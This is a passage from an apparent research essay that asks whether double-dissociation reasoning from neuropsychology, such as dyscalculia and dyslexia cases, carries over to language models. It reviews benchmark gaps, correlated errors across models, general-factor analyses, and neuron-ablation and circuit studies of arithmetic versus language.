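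In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave the same models several tasks. Five models scored at least 86% on basic arithmetic but struggled with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The solver has to search for a useful relationship, for instance by setting aside a 6 and trying to make 4 from the rest. The high arithmetic scores were partly a result of selection, because Rahman and Mishra had already excluded three models that scored below 80% on a preliminary arithmetic test. Studies of dyscalculia that leave out poor readers find normal reading scores for the same reason. The gap between the two tasks looks like intact calculation with a poor feel for numbers, but the puzzle may simply be harder, since it requires a search that the arithmetic problems don't.

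Ni divides numerical ability into understanding what a numeral stands for, which includes comparing sizes and converting formats, and carrying out procedures such as addition. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and both settings of Gemini 3 all did better at understanding numerals than at carrying out procedures, and Ni calls this a dissociation. But it is the same single dissociation in all four cases, since no model showed the reverse. If procedures are harder, a general weakness would produce this result in every model.

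Ni's other results contain a better candidate for a double dissociation. Gemini 3 did better than GPT-5.4 on isolated number tasks but worse when the numbers were in passages or word problems.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks, numbers of ordinary length | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| Isolated tasks, longer numbers | 40.2% | 85.0% |
| Arithmetic within a passage | 84.8% | 77.0% |
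| School word problems | 96.8% | 78.2% |

Each model is ahead on one kind of task, so the scores meet the strict definition of a double dissociation. Taken at face value, they rule out the explanation that one model just has more of a single general ability. But the word-problem scores are suspicious. Ni notes that leading models get over 95% on the standard version of these problems, yet Gemini 3 got only 26.4% with minimal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 75.7% to 85.5% when each problem had an extra clause, which should have made it harder. These results could easily come from how the models' answers were extracted. If so, the crossover would reflect how well each model followed the answer format more than how well it handled numbers.

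## Can two language models trained on much the same text count as two separate cases?

Even if the crossover between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 is real, the two models are not separate in the way that CG and IH were. The cause of CG's brain damage had no connection with IH's dementia. But developers train language models on overlapping collections of web pages, using similar methods, and many models are adjusted copies of earlier ones. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) cut their sample from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard to 591, mostly by removing models that were too similar to others.

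Training two models on much the same text does not affect the argument that a crossover rules out a single resource. Their similarity can even make the comparison more informative, because nothing the two models have in common can explain the difference between them.

If ten unrelated patients could read well but not add, the pattern would be unlikely to be a quirk of one person's history. But ten language models with this profile may all have learned from web pages that contain few long sums. Their failures would then reflect the same gap in the training text and would not count as ten separate cases.

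### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

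Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using another measure. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

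Some of the overlap beyond what random choice would produce probably has nothing to do with shared training. People who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same tempting answer, and if the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and appear to share a mistake. But neither explanation accounts for the extra agreement between models from the same company, which was 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm after allowing for accuracy.

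### How many cases are twelve models?

Averaging the results of n unrelated cases divides their variance, a measure of random spread, by n. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, averaging divides the variance by a smaller number:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the results of n models have a correlation of ρ with one another, the effective number of cases is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Twelve models whose results correlate at 0.5 therefore count as 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8 cases. Adding more models soon adds little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example.

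| Models | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong about 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

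Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors more independent. The two most similar models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors correlated at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the remaining seven counted as 1.9 independent models. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, though this treats the people as interchangeable.

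The effective number also depends on what researchers measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two by a count of right and wrong answers, but between 2.3 and 6.5 by measures that compared their answers with the full spread of human answers. Repeating a test on one model adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

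None of these correlations comes from long addition, where they could be higher or lower. Bie and colleagues' results suggest that some errors in long addition have shared causes. When their models misaligned two numbers, the size of the shift usually matched how the models' tokens group digits, either in threes or singly. As evidence about misalignment, their six models may therefore be closer to two cases, one for each way of grouping digits, than to six.

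### Does one general ability explain the scores?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Psychologists find the same in people and summarise it with a general factor, a single score for each person that accounts for as much of the variation across the tests as possible. Ilić and Gignac calculated such a factor for their 591 models from 12 tests of mathematics, reasoning, reading and knowledge. It accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

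Later studies found factors at least as strong. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), the largest factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by 19 tasks across 4,395 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models and five tests. The main exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which found three factors, but in only 29 models.

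If number were a separate ability, mathematics tests should correlate more with each other than with other tests. There is little evidence that they do. Ilić and Gignac found that the reading and knowledge tests shared a factor beyond the general one, but found no such factor for mathematics as a whole. One of the mathematics scores was the best single indicator of the general factor. Still, scores on school word problems had a correlation of only 0.58 with scores on choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, so many models could be good at one and poor at the other.

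A factor analysis could fail to detect a narrow weakness that all models share equally, because correlations depend only on differences between models. If every model's score on long addition fell by 20 percentage points, none of the correlations would change and the general factor would be just as strong. A strong general factor therefore doesn't establish that models' arithmetic errors come from a general deficit.

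A general factor can also arise without a general ability. Suppose that arithmetic and reading depend on separate parts of a model, but that larger models with more training are better at both. Let each score be 0.8 times the model's scale plus 0.6 times an independent influence specific to that score, with all quantities measured in standard deviations. The two scores will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 across all models, and of zero among models of the same scale. Similarly, height and vocabulary would correlate in a group of children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age.

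By coincidence, the average correlation between tasks in Kearns's data was also 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of the number of parameters, so model size explains only part of the pattern. Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is a stand-in for size. When Kearns included size in the analysis and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The same rescaling without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

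Scale also depends on more than the number of parameters, since a small model trained on a great deal of text can outperform a larger one trained on less. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) therefore relates the main dimensions of benchmark scores to training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, at a rate that differs between families of models. Release date matters too, partly because newer models are usually trained with more compute. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. The research organisation Epoch AI likewise warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

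Krakauer also removed the general factor itself and found that models that did better than expected on school word problems tended to do worse than expected on graduate-level science questions, with a correlation of −0.80. This method tends to create negative correlations, so the result may not show that the models have opposite profiles. When five tests count about equally towards the general factor, each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that does better than expected on one test must do worse than expected on others. This alone would make the average correlation between tests about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. When Krakauer removed only the effect of release date, word problems and science had a positive correlation of 0.47.

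Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. A shortage of that single ability would naturally explain poor arithmetic in the deep world, but in the contingent world it might mean only that developers had not worked on arithmetic.

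Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor. Several Claude models were relatively good at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, while GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI attributes this to Anthropic's priorities. If that is right, the contrast reflects what the developers trained their models to do and need not reflect any division inside the models.

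### Practice that looks like ability

Uneven practice can also make a single model look as if it has a narrow deficit. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-style models trained on the Pile, a text collection available for inspection, and counted how often the terms in arithmetic and unit-conversion problems appeared there. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on problems with the most common 10% of terms than on those with the rarest 10%.

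A researcher who tested such a model on rare numbers and common words would find poor arithmetic and good reading, even if the model learned both equally well from the same amount of practice. The same problem arises with Shallice's patient who could read common words but not rare ones. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which may make the sums easier, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

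Leading models can now add 100-digit numbers when they reason in writing. The frequency of particular numbers cannot explain this, because a random 100-digit number has almost certainly never appeared on any web page. To add numbers that long, a model must have learned a method, and how well it learns that method depends on how many worked examples it has seen and how they were set out.

The way sums are written can greatly affect how well a model learns arithmetic. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, found that a model could not learn to add five-digit numbers when it read them in chunks such as "32". Models learned from very few examples when the digits were written in a suitable way, but neither more examples nor more parameters gave them a rule that worked regardless of the lengths they had trained on. Lee, Lee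 and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, found that simple changes to the conventional format made small networks much more accurate. A weakness that many models share could therefore come partly from the way people write sums on the web.

Unequal practice can also produce opposite profiles. For instance, one developer might add a lot of worked arithmetic to the training text, and another might add novels. Similarly, faulty examples produced a selective deficit in one of McClelland and Lupyan's networks.

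### Where would the reverse case come from?

Very small networks can do arithmetic without language. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes training a network with 701,000 parameters and a vocabulary of five symbols to add or multiply binary numbers, which contain only zeros and ones. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on Lee and colleagues' study, asked two AI coding agents to build the smallest network that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. One agent's network had 6,080 parameters and the other's had 1,644. Other people have since built much smaller ones.

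Any of these adding networks, or even a pocket calculator, could complete a formal double dissociation with a language model that often gets ten-digit sums wrong. IH was informative because, like CG, he had learned both to speak and to calculate before he became ill. A network trained only on sums never had any language to lose, so it belongs to a different population. Pairing it with a language model would rule out the explanation that both abilities depend on a single resource, but nobody would have proposed that for such different systems.

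The small networks are still useful evidence about what addition requires. If 1,644 parameters are enough for ten-digit sums, a lack of parameters is not why a model with billions fails at them. The failure could still come from a general shortage of something else, such as reliability over many steps.

A better reverse case would be a general-purpose model that adds long numbers reliably but does badly at reading or reasoning tasks that similar models handle well. Developers have little reason to release one. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, which makes the available models a poor sample of those that could exist. Neuropsychologists publish striking cases, whereas a company would probably retrain a model that could add but not hold a conversation. Failing to find a reverse case among released models would therefore be weak evidence that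 arithmetic and language cannot fail independently.

In a very large collection, the risk is instead that opposite deficits will turn up by chance. Kearns's 4,395 models form about 9.7 million pairs. If opposite deficits arose by chance at the rate found in Plunkett and Bandelow's damaged networks, about 1.3 per million pairs, the collection would still contain about a dozen such pairs. If some models were near copies of each other, one chance result could appear in several pairs and look like several independent discoveries.

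Researchers can create the cases themselves instead of relying on whatever models companies release. They could take two copies of one trained model and disable a different part in each. If one copy could then add but not read, and the other could read but not add, only the damage could explain the difference, because both copies had exactly the same training.

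## What happens to arithmetic and language when parts of a model are disabled?

To disable the part of a model that does arithmetic, researchers first have to find it. The larger models in these experiments have over a million neurons each, so disabling them one by one and repeating every test would take too long. Instead, researchers usually estimate how much each neuron matters to a task, then disable the neurons with the highest estimates.

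Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, made this estimate using pairs of problems that are almost the same but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They recorded every neuron's activity on both problems and calculated

score = (activity on 86 + 15 − activity on 86 + 16) × effect on the answer

The effect on the answer is how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 would change if the neuron became slightly more active. The following example uses invented numbers to show what the formula selects.

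| Neuron | Activity on 86 + 15 | Activity on 86 + 16 | Effect on the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the difference and affects the answer | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Responds to the difference but does not affect the answer | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the answer but is equally active on both problems | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The score is only an estimate, because a large change in activity may not have the effect that a small change suggests. Han and colleagues therefore took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. While the model did a different task, they disabled these neurons by giving them the activity they would have had on the other problem in a pair. For example, while the model worked out 666 ÷ 18, the neurons that mattered most for addition would behave as if the problem were 486 ÷ 18. If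 division depends on those neurons too, the model may answer 27 instead of 37.

### Opposite deficits in the same model

Han and colleagues tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains. The language tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects. The formal tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. In the physical tasks, the models had to judge, for instance, whether an object would float, and in the social tasks, how someone would feel after losing a competition. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average.

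| Neurons disabled | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The contrast for social reasoning was not statistically significant, but those for language and formal reasoning were very clear and together form a double dissociation. A copy of the model without its language neurons does worse at language but better at formal reasoning than a copy without its formal-reasoning neurons. Unequal practice cannot explain this, since both are copies of the same trained model.

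The published averages combine the other three domains, so they do not isolate the effect of disabling formal-reasoning neurons on language. That effect must have been small, because language tasks lost an average of only 0.4 points when Han and colleagues disabled neurons from the other domains, and more than half of those sets of neurons came from formal tasks.

Chance is not a good explanation either. Plunkett and Bandelow searched thousands of randomly damaged networks for opposite deficits, whereas Han and colleagues used one task to choose each set of neurons, then tested how disabling that set affected other tasks. In all six models, performance fell more on tasks from the same domain than on tasks from other domains.

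The neurons might still have been responding to vocabulary, since sums contain numbers and social problems contain people. To check this, Han and colleagues looked for the same groups of neurons in GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that could do the language tasks but hardly any of the others. The language neurons were still distinct, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were barely separate from one another. Grouping the tasks by similar wording also recovered the four domains much less well than grouping them by shared neurons. The separation between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to depend on whether the model can do the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

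### Arithmetic and logic

Of the 20 formal tasks, nine were arithmetic, four were logic and seven were code or simple algorithms. The double dissociation is therefore between language and formal reasoning as a whole, not number alone. Han and colleagues grouped these tasks because people use the same brain network for all of them, one that helps with many kinds of demanding work. A model without its formal-reasoning neurons might have the equivalent of dyscalculia, or it might have trouble with any problem that requires applying rules exactly, and the average scores would look the same in either case.

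*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to damage a model's arithmetic while leaving its logic almost untouched. The researchers were trying to stop the model from reciting text it had memorised. They used loss curvature, which measures how steeply a model's average prediction error rises when a combination of its parameters is changed slightly. Curvature is high for combinations that matter to many kinds of text, and low for those that matter a great deal to one memorised passage but hardly at all to anything else. The researchers removed the combinations with the lowest curvature from three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

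| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both before and after the edit, the model correctly calculated that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160. The original model added the three numbers to get 260, but the edited model got 220. The edited model still set up the right calculation and got only the final sum wrong.

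Arithmetic got worse along with the recall of facts, and the model lost rare facts, such as who runs a particular company, much more often than common ones. We would expect arithmetic to suffer if the model had memorised simple sums as people memorise times tables. But Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may instead need precise machinery that few other tasks use. Such machinery would also have low average curvature, so the edit would remove it even if the model had not memorised any sums. They say they can only speculate about which explanation is right.

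This is only a single dissociation, because no edit damaged logic and spared arithmetic. Arithmetic may simply be more fragile. A small disturbance is enough to turn 260 into 220, whereas a true-or-false answer can stay the same under a large one and is right half the time by chance. This explanation is less likely given that, on a multiple-choice exam, the model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. Both subjects used the same format, so format alone does not explain the difference.

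A rough calculation shows that Merullo and colleagues' result can be compatible with Han and colleagues' decision to treat arithmetic and logic as one domain, although the two seem to conflict. The 20 formal tasks form 380 combinations in which neurons identified with one task are disabled and the model is tested on another. In 126 of these, both tasks are of the same type, such as two arithmetic tasks. If the damage affected only tasks of the same type, the loss in those 126 combinations would have to average about 97 points to produce the overall average of 32. That would be almost total failure, so some damage probably did spread between types.

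But it could all have spread between arithmetic and code, which would not be surprising because several of the code tasks involve arithmetic. If logic were completely separate from both, the loss in the other 252 combinations would have to average only about 48 points, which is quite possible. Han and colleagues' averages therefore don't show whether arithmetic and logic depend on the same neurons, but their results for individual pairs of tasks could.

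Even if the neurons do overlap, both studies could be right. Each combination of parameters that Merullo and colleagues removed can involve many neurons, so their edit could remove what the shared neurons contribute only to arithmetic and leave what they contribute to logic.

### Digits, number words and word problems

Neurons that matter for sums might handle arithmetic or only digits. Han and colleagues included sums written in words as well as symbols, and found that arithmetic tasks in different formats drew on the same neurons. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) examined the question more closely in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for each task's circuit, which is the subset of a model's parts and connections that the task depends on.

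Han and colleagues had disabled a few neurons and left the rest alone. Kisako and colleagues did the reverse. They kept the 2.5% of connections that mattered most for one task and disrupted all the others with activity from a different problem. They then measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right answer remained:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact − preference on the altered problem) / (normal preference − preference on the altered problem)

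Suppose the model's preference for the right answer is normally 5 and falls to −3 on the altered problem. If the preference is 3.4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (3.4 + 3) / (5 + 3), or 0.8, which means the circuit alone recovers 80% of the difference between the two. Kisako and colleagues could also test one task's circuit on another task to see whether it was enough for both.

The model used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a noticeably different circuit to write "2 * 1 + 3" in words. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the input. Circuits for arithmetic were of little use for grammar, and vice versa.

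Kisako and colleagues also asked the models which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. A person needs to know this to get the right answer, but the models used largely different circuits to answer this question and to calculate. Perhaps the models do not work through an expression one operation at a time, the way people learn to at school. If so, dividing their arithmetic into number facts and calculation procedures may not match how they produce answers.

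Models may process arithmetic in word problems separately from arithmetic in equations. In an earlier study, *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) recorded the activity inside three models as they read equations and ordinary text. A simple classifier distinguished the two with 100% accuracy in every layer, even when the equations were written in words. But it always classified school word problems as language, although solving them takes arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues concluded that models may have several arithmetic regions for different kinds of problem.

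That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The classifier also perfectly separated equations in digits from equations in words, yet the later study found that models use similar circuits for both. The classifier needs only some consistent difference in activity, which the ordinary words in word problems could provide. The classifier study did not disable anything, so it cannot show which activity the models use to calculate. In the later study, the circuit for word problems fell between those for calculating and for rewriting expressions, but the models answered only 11% to 37% of the word problems correctly. It is unclear whether a model that fails at bare sums would also fail at the same sums in a story.

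### Choosing what to disable

Results also depend on how researchers choose the neurons. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences than to the strings. Setting the top 1% to zero severely damaged language in all ten models tested. Most models normally continue "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and they still did after losing the same number of randomly chosen units. After losing the language units, Mistral 7B mostly repeated "fool".

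The method worked less well for reasoning, where only three of the ten models had units whose removal caused a specific deficit. Some of the same researchers then tested it on more models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). They looked for mathematical units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. On a test of mathematics problems, disabling the 1% of units with the lowest activity did more harm than disabling the 1% with the highest. Disabling the mathematical units also harmed the models' understanding of other people's beliefs more than disabling the units selected for that ability.

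A likely reason is that the comparison cancels out whatever hard and easy sums have in common. A neuron that helps with every addition would be active in both, so the comparison would miss it. The units it does find may respond to difficulty, which would explain why they also matter for social problems. Han and colleagues avoided this by taking each neuron's effect on the answer into account. Jamaa and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence against this way of finding mathematical units than against their existence.

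Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, selected parameters instead of neurons. They ranked them by multiplying each parameter's size by the activity it acted on, once while the model did mathematics problems and once during reading or general-knowledge questions. When they removed the parameters ranked highest for mathematics, the model lost its other abilities too. They then narrowed the selection to parameters that ranked high for mathematics but not for the other tasks, which in Llama 3.2 1B were less than 2% of all parameters. Removing these eliminated almost all of the model's ability to do school mathematics problems, but harmed its reading and general knowledge only about as much as removing random parameters did.

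The remaining parameters were spread fairly evenly through the layers, so the model has no mathematical region comparable to the brain's parietal lobe. Increasing these parameters by 10% improved mathematics with little effect on the other tests. The same procedure worked in four other models with up to 8 billion parameters, though a smaller increase worked better for the largest.

It is less clear that Christ and colleagues' damaged model had lost arithmetic, because it could no longer write a coherent solution. In Merullo and colleagues' sheep problem, the edited model gave a sensible solution with one wrong sum. Christ and colleagues' mathematics problems required a worked answer of several steps, while their other tests mostly required a choice between given options, so the damage could have affected the ability to write out a chain of reasoning on any subject. A long written problem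 without numbers would have been a better comparison. Christ and colleagues also tried eight cut-offs for the lists and reported the most successful one, which probably makes the contrast look somewhat sharper than it is.

### Shared neurons

In the smallest of Han and colleagues' models, each task had a list of 1,311 important neurons. Two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 260 of these, and two tasks from different domains shared roughly 80, whereas random lists of the same length would share about one. Tasks in the same domain therefore overlap more, but most of the neurons on one task's list are missing from another's, and a fair number are important to more than one domain.

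The size of the contrast between domains depends on how many neurons researchers count as important. Han and colleagues tried four cut-offs in Qwen2.5-32B and found the following losses, in percentage points.

| Share of neurons disabled | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
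| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The deficit looks almost completely specific at the strictest cut-off, but at 5% the model has a severe deficit in one domain and a substantial one everywhere else. Importance declines gradually down the list, so neither cut-off is the correct one. Kisako and colleagues had the same problem with circuits. When they fixed the size of the circuit for writing an expression in words at 2.5% of connections, it could also do some sums. This ability mostly disappeared when they used the smallest circuit that could write expressions in words.

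The way researchers disable neurons matters even more. When Han and colleagues replaced the activity of the formal-reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B with their activity from the altered problem, accuracy on other formal tasks fell by 32.9 points. It fell by 8.0 points when they used the neurons' average activity instead, and by only 6.2 when they set the neurons to zero. The damage stayed mostly within the domain each time, but misleading activity caused far more damage than no activity.

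Suppose, for example, that a model's neurons together favour the correct answer, 101, over 102 by 10 points, and that 20 of the neurons contribute 6 of those points. If those 20 are set to zero, the model still favours 101 by 4 points and answers correctly. If they instead behave as if the right answer were 102, they contribute −6 points, so the total falls to −2 and the model answers 102. Changing the activity of these 20 neurons can therefore reverse the answer, even though the model can do the sum without them.

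A small set of neurons can therefore have a large and specific effect without being a module, meaning a separate mechanism that does the whole job. Conversely, tasks that share few connections may still depend on each other. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few shared connections may be important to several tasks. If two circuits share only 3% of their connections but both pass their results through that 3%, damage there would harm both.

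Plaut's old network, in which every connection helped with both concrete and abstract words, is also a reason to be careful about naming parts. Han and colleagues' double dissociation is good evidence that language and formal reasoning depend on different neurons to a considerable extent. It is weaker evidence that "language" and "formal reasoning" are the best descriptions of those neurons, because these names come from the tasks used to find them, and different tasks could have suggested a different division.

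### Location and cause

Han and colleagues used only problems a model had answered correctly in both versions. This makes sense for finding what a correct answer depends on, but it excludes every sum the intact model gets wrong. The sums in these experiments were also short. Han and colleagues' additions used numbers of up to three digits, and Kisako and colleagues' models mostly had to combine three small numbers. Bie and colleagues' models made most of their errors on much longer sums.

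Suppose a model misaligns two long numbers because of how its tokens divide them. The neurons that add digits may then work correctly on the wrong pairs of digits, like a person who reads 38 as 32 and multiplies it correctly. Disabling those neurons would still ruin the model's arithmetic, because every correct sum depends on them. It would have much the same effect in a model whose adding neurons were faulty but still got some sums right, so the ablation would be weak evidence about whether those neurons caused the original errors.

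## What is learned by giving a network a known deficit, or by repairing one?

A method for finding the cause of errors is easiest to check on a network whose fault is already known. Researchers can build a fault into a network before training it, then ask whether anyone could identify the fault from the network's mistakes.

Strock, Mistry and Menon (2025), in *Personalized deep neural networks reveal mechanisms of math learning disabilities in children*, built networks that saw pictures of handwritten additions and subtractions and chose an answer from 0 to 18. The 17 versions differed only in gain, which is how strongly each unit responds to its input:

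response = G × input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise

The gain, G, ranged from 1 to 5. High gain represents overexcitable neurons, which some brain studies have linked to poor performance in mathematics in children. All the networks eventually solved more than 95% of the problems, but the one with the lowest gain needed about 1,400 training steps and the slowest needed up to 3,800. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's past-tense networks also performed well with oversensitive units when the fault was present from the start.

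Strock and colleagues then paired each of 45 children aged 7 to 9 with the network whose accuracy after 1,100 steps best matched the child's score on a standard mathematics test. Twenty-one of the children had mathematical learning disabilities, but their reading and IQ were similar to the other children's. The networks paired with these 21 had an average gain of 4.76, compared with 2.73 for the rest. Because higher gain meant lower accuracy, the matching was bound to give high-gain networks to low-scoring children, so the difference is not evidence that the children with disabilities have overexcitable neurons.

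The brain scans are a better test. Addition and subtraction produced more similar activity in high-gain networks, and the similarity predicted for each child correlated at 0.62 with the similarity measured in that child's brain. But each prediction depended only on the child's test score, so any fault that slowed learning and made activity for the two operations more similar would probably have predicted the brain measurements about as well. Strock and colleagues claim only that high gain is sufficient to cause such difficulties, not that it is necessary.

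The answers alone would not have revealed the fault. The networks with the highest gain used only eight or nine of the 19 possible answers, but a normal network with too little training would probably do the same, because the number of different answers rose almost in step with accuracy throughout training. The fault was general, affecting every unit, but it could only appear as trouble with arithmetic because the networks did nothing else. Testing whether it would spare reading, as it would have to in these children, would require a network that learned both.

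*Exploring a Cognitive Architecture for Learning Arithmetic Equations* (Gawin, 2024) simulated dyscalculia in a smaller system by removing units from either a network that encoded numbers or one that memorised sums. Each network learned less once enough units were gone. Gawin reported only the percentage each network got right and did not test the two together, so the experiment cannot show whether the two faults would cause different arithmetic errors.

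### Inducing dyslexia

Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, damaged a model that could already read. Their main model, Qwen2-VL-72B, accepts pictures as well as text. They found the units that responded more to pictures of words than to scrambled words, faces or objects. They then set more and more of these units to zero until the model's accuracy at telling real words from invented ones fell below 65%, their threshold for dyslexia. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers.

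| Test | Change after removing word units | Change after removing random units |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real words from invented ones | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles | No significant change | −21% |
| Matching a sentence to a picture | +10% | −13% |

Random damage harmed reading and puzzles equally, so it is hard to explain the selective deficit by saying that reading is more fragile. The evidence that reasoning survived is weaker, because the puzzle test had only 12 items. The result also depended on the type of layer the units were in. When Honarmand and colleagues removed word units from other types of layer, puzzle performance suffered more than reading, so a unit's preference for words is evidently a poor guide to its function in the model.

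The model's errors would have suggested the wrong cause. Its accuracy fell by 8% on items that test the sounds of words, such as "beaf", which sounds like a real word, but did not fall significantly on items with swapped letters, such as "golve". A psychologist who saw this pattern in a person would suspect a problem with sounds. But the model had never heard speech, and the researchers had chosen the units for their response to written words. The two falls may also not differ reliably from each other, even though only one was significant. The damage came after training, so the case is closer to CG's acquired loss of reading than to developmental dyslexia.

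### When a model lacks a part

Researchers can use a model's lack of machinery for sounds as evidence about people. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, did this with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Someone with aphasia may call a picture of a cat a "dog", which is close in meaning, or a "mat", which is close in sound. According to a leading theory, people first choose a word and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA, the model in this study, chooses words but has no stage that assembles sounds. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model and patients would make errors of meaning on the same pictures, but not errors of sound.

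They added random noise to the model's connections, had it name 175 pictures at many levels of damage, and compared the results with those of 88 patients. For each type of error, the table shows how closely the pictures that caused it in the model matched those that caused it in patients.

| Response to a picture of a cat | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Related in meaning ("dog") | Match | 0.32 |
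| Related in meaning and sound ("rat") | Match | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | Match | 0.44 |
| No answer | Unclear | 0.42 |
| Invented word that sounds like the target | Unclear | 0.35 |
| Real word related only in sound ("mat") | No match | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the target | No match | 0.08 |

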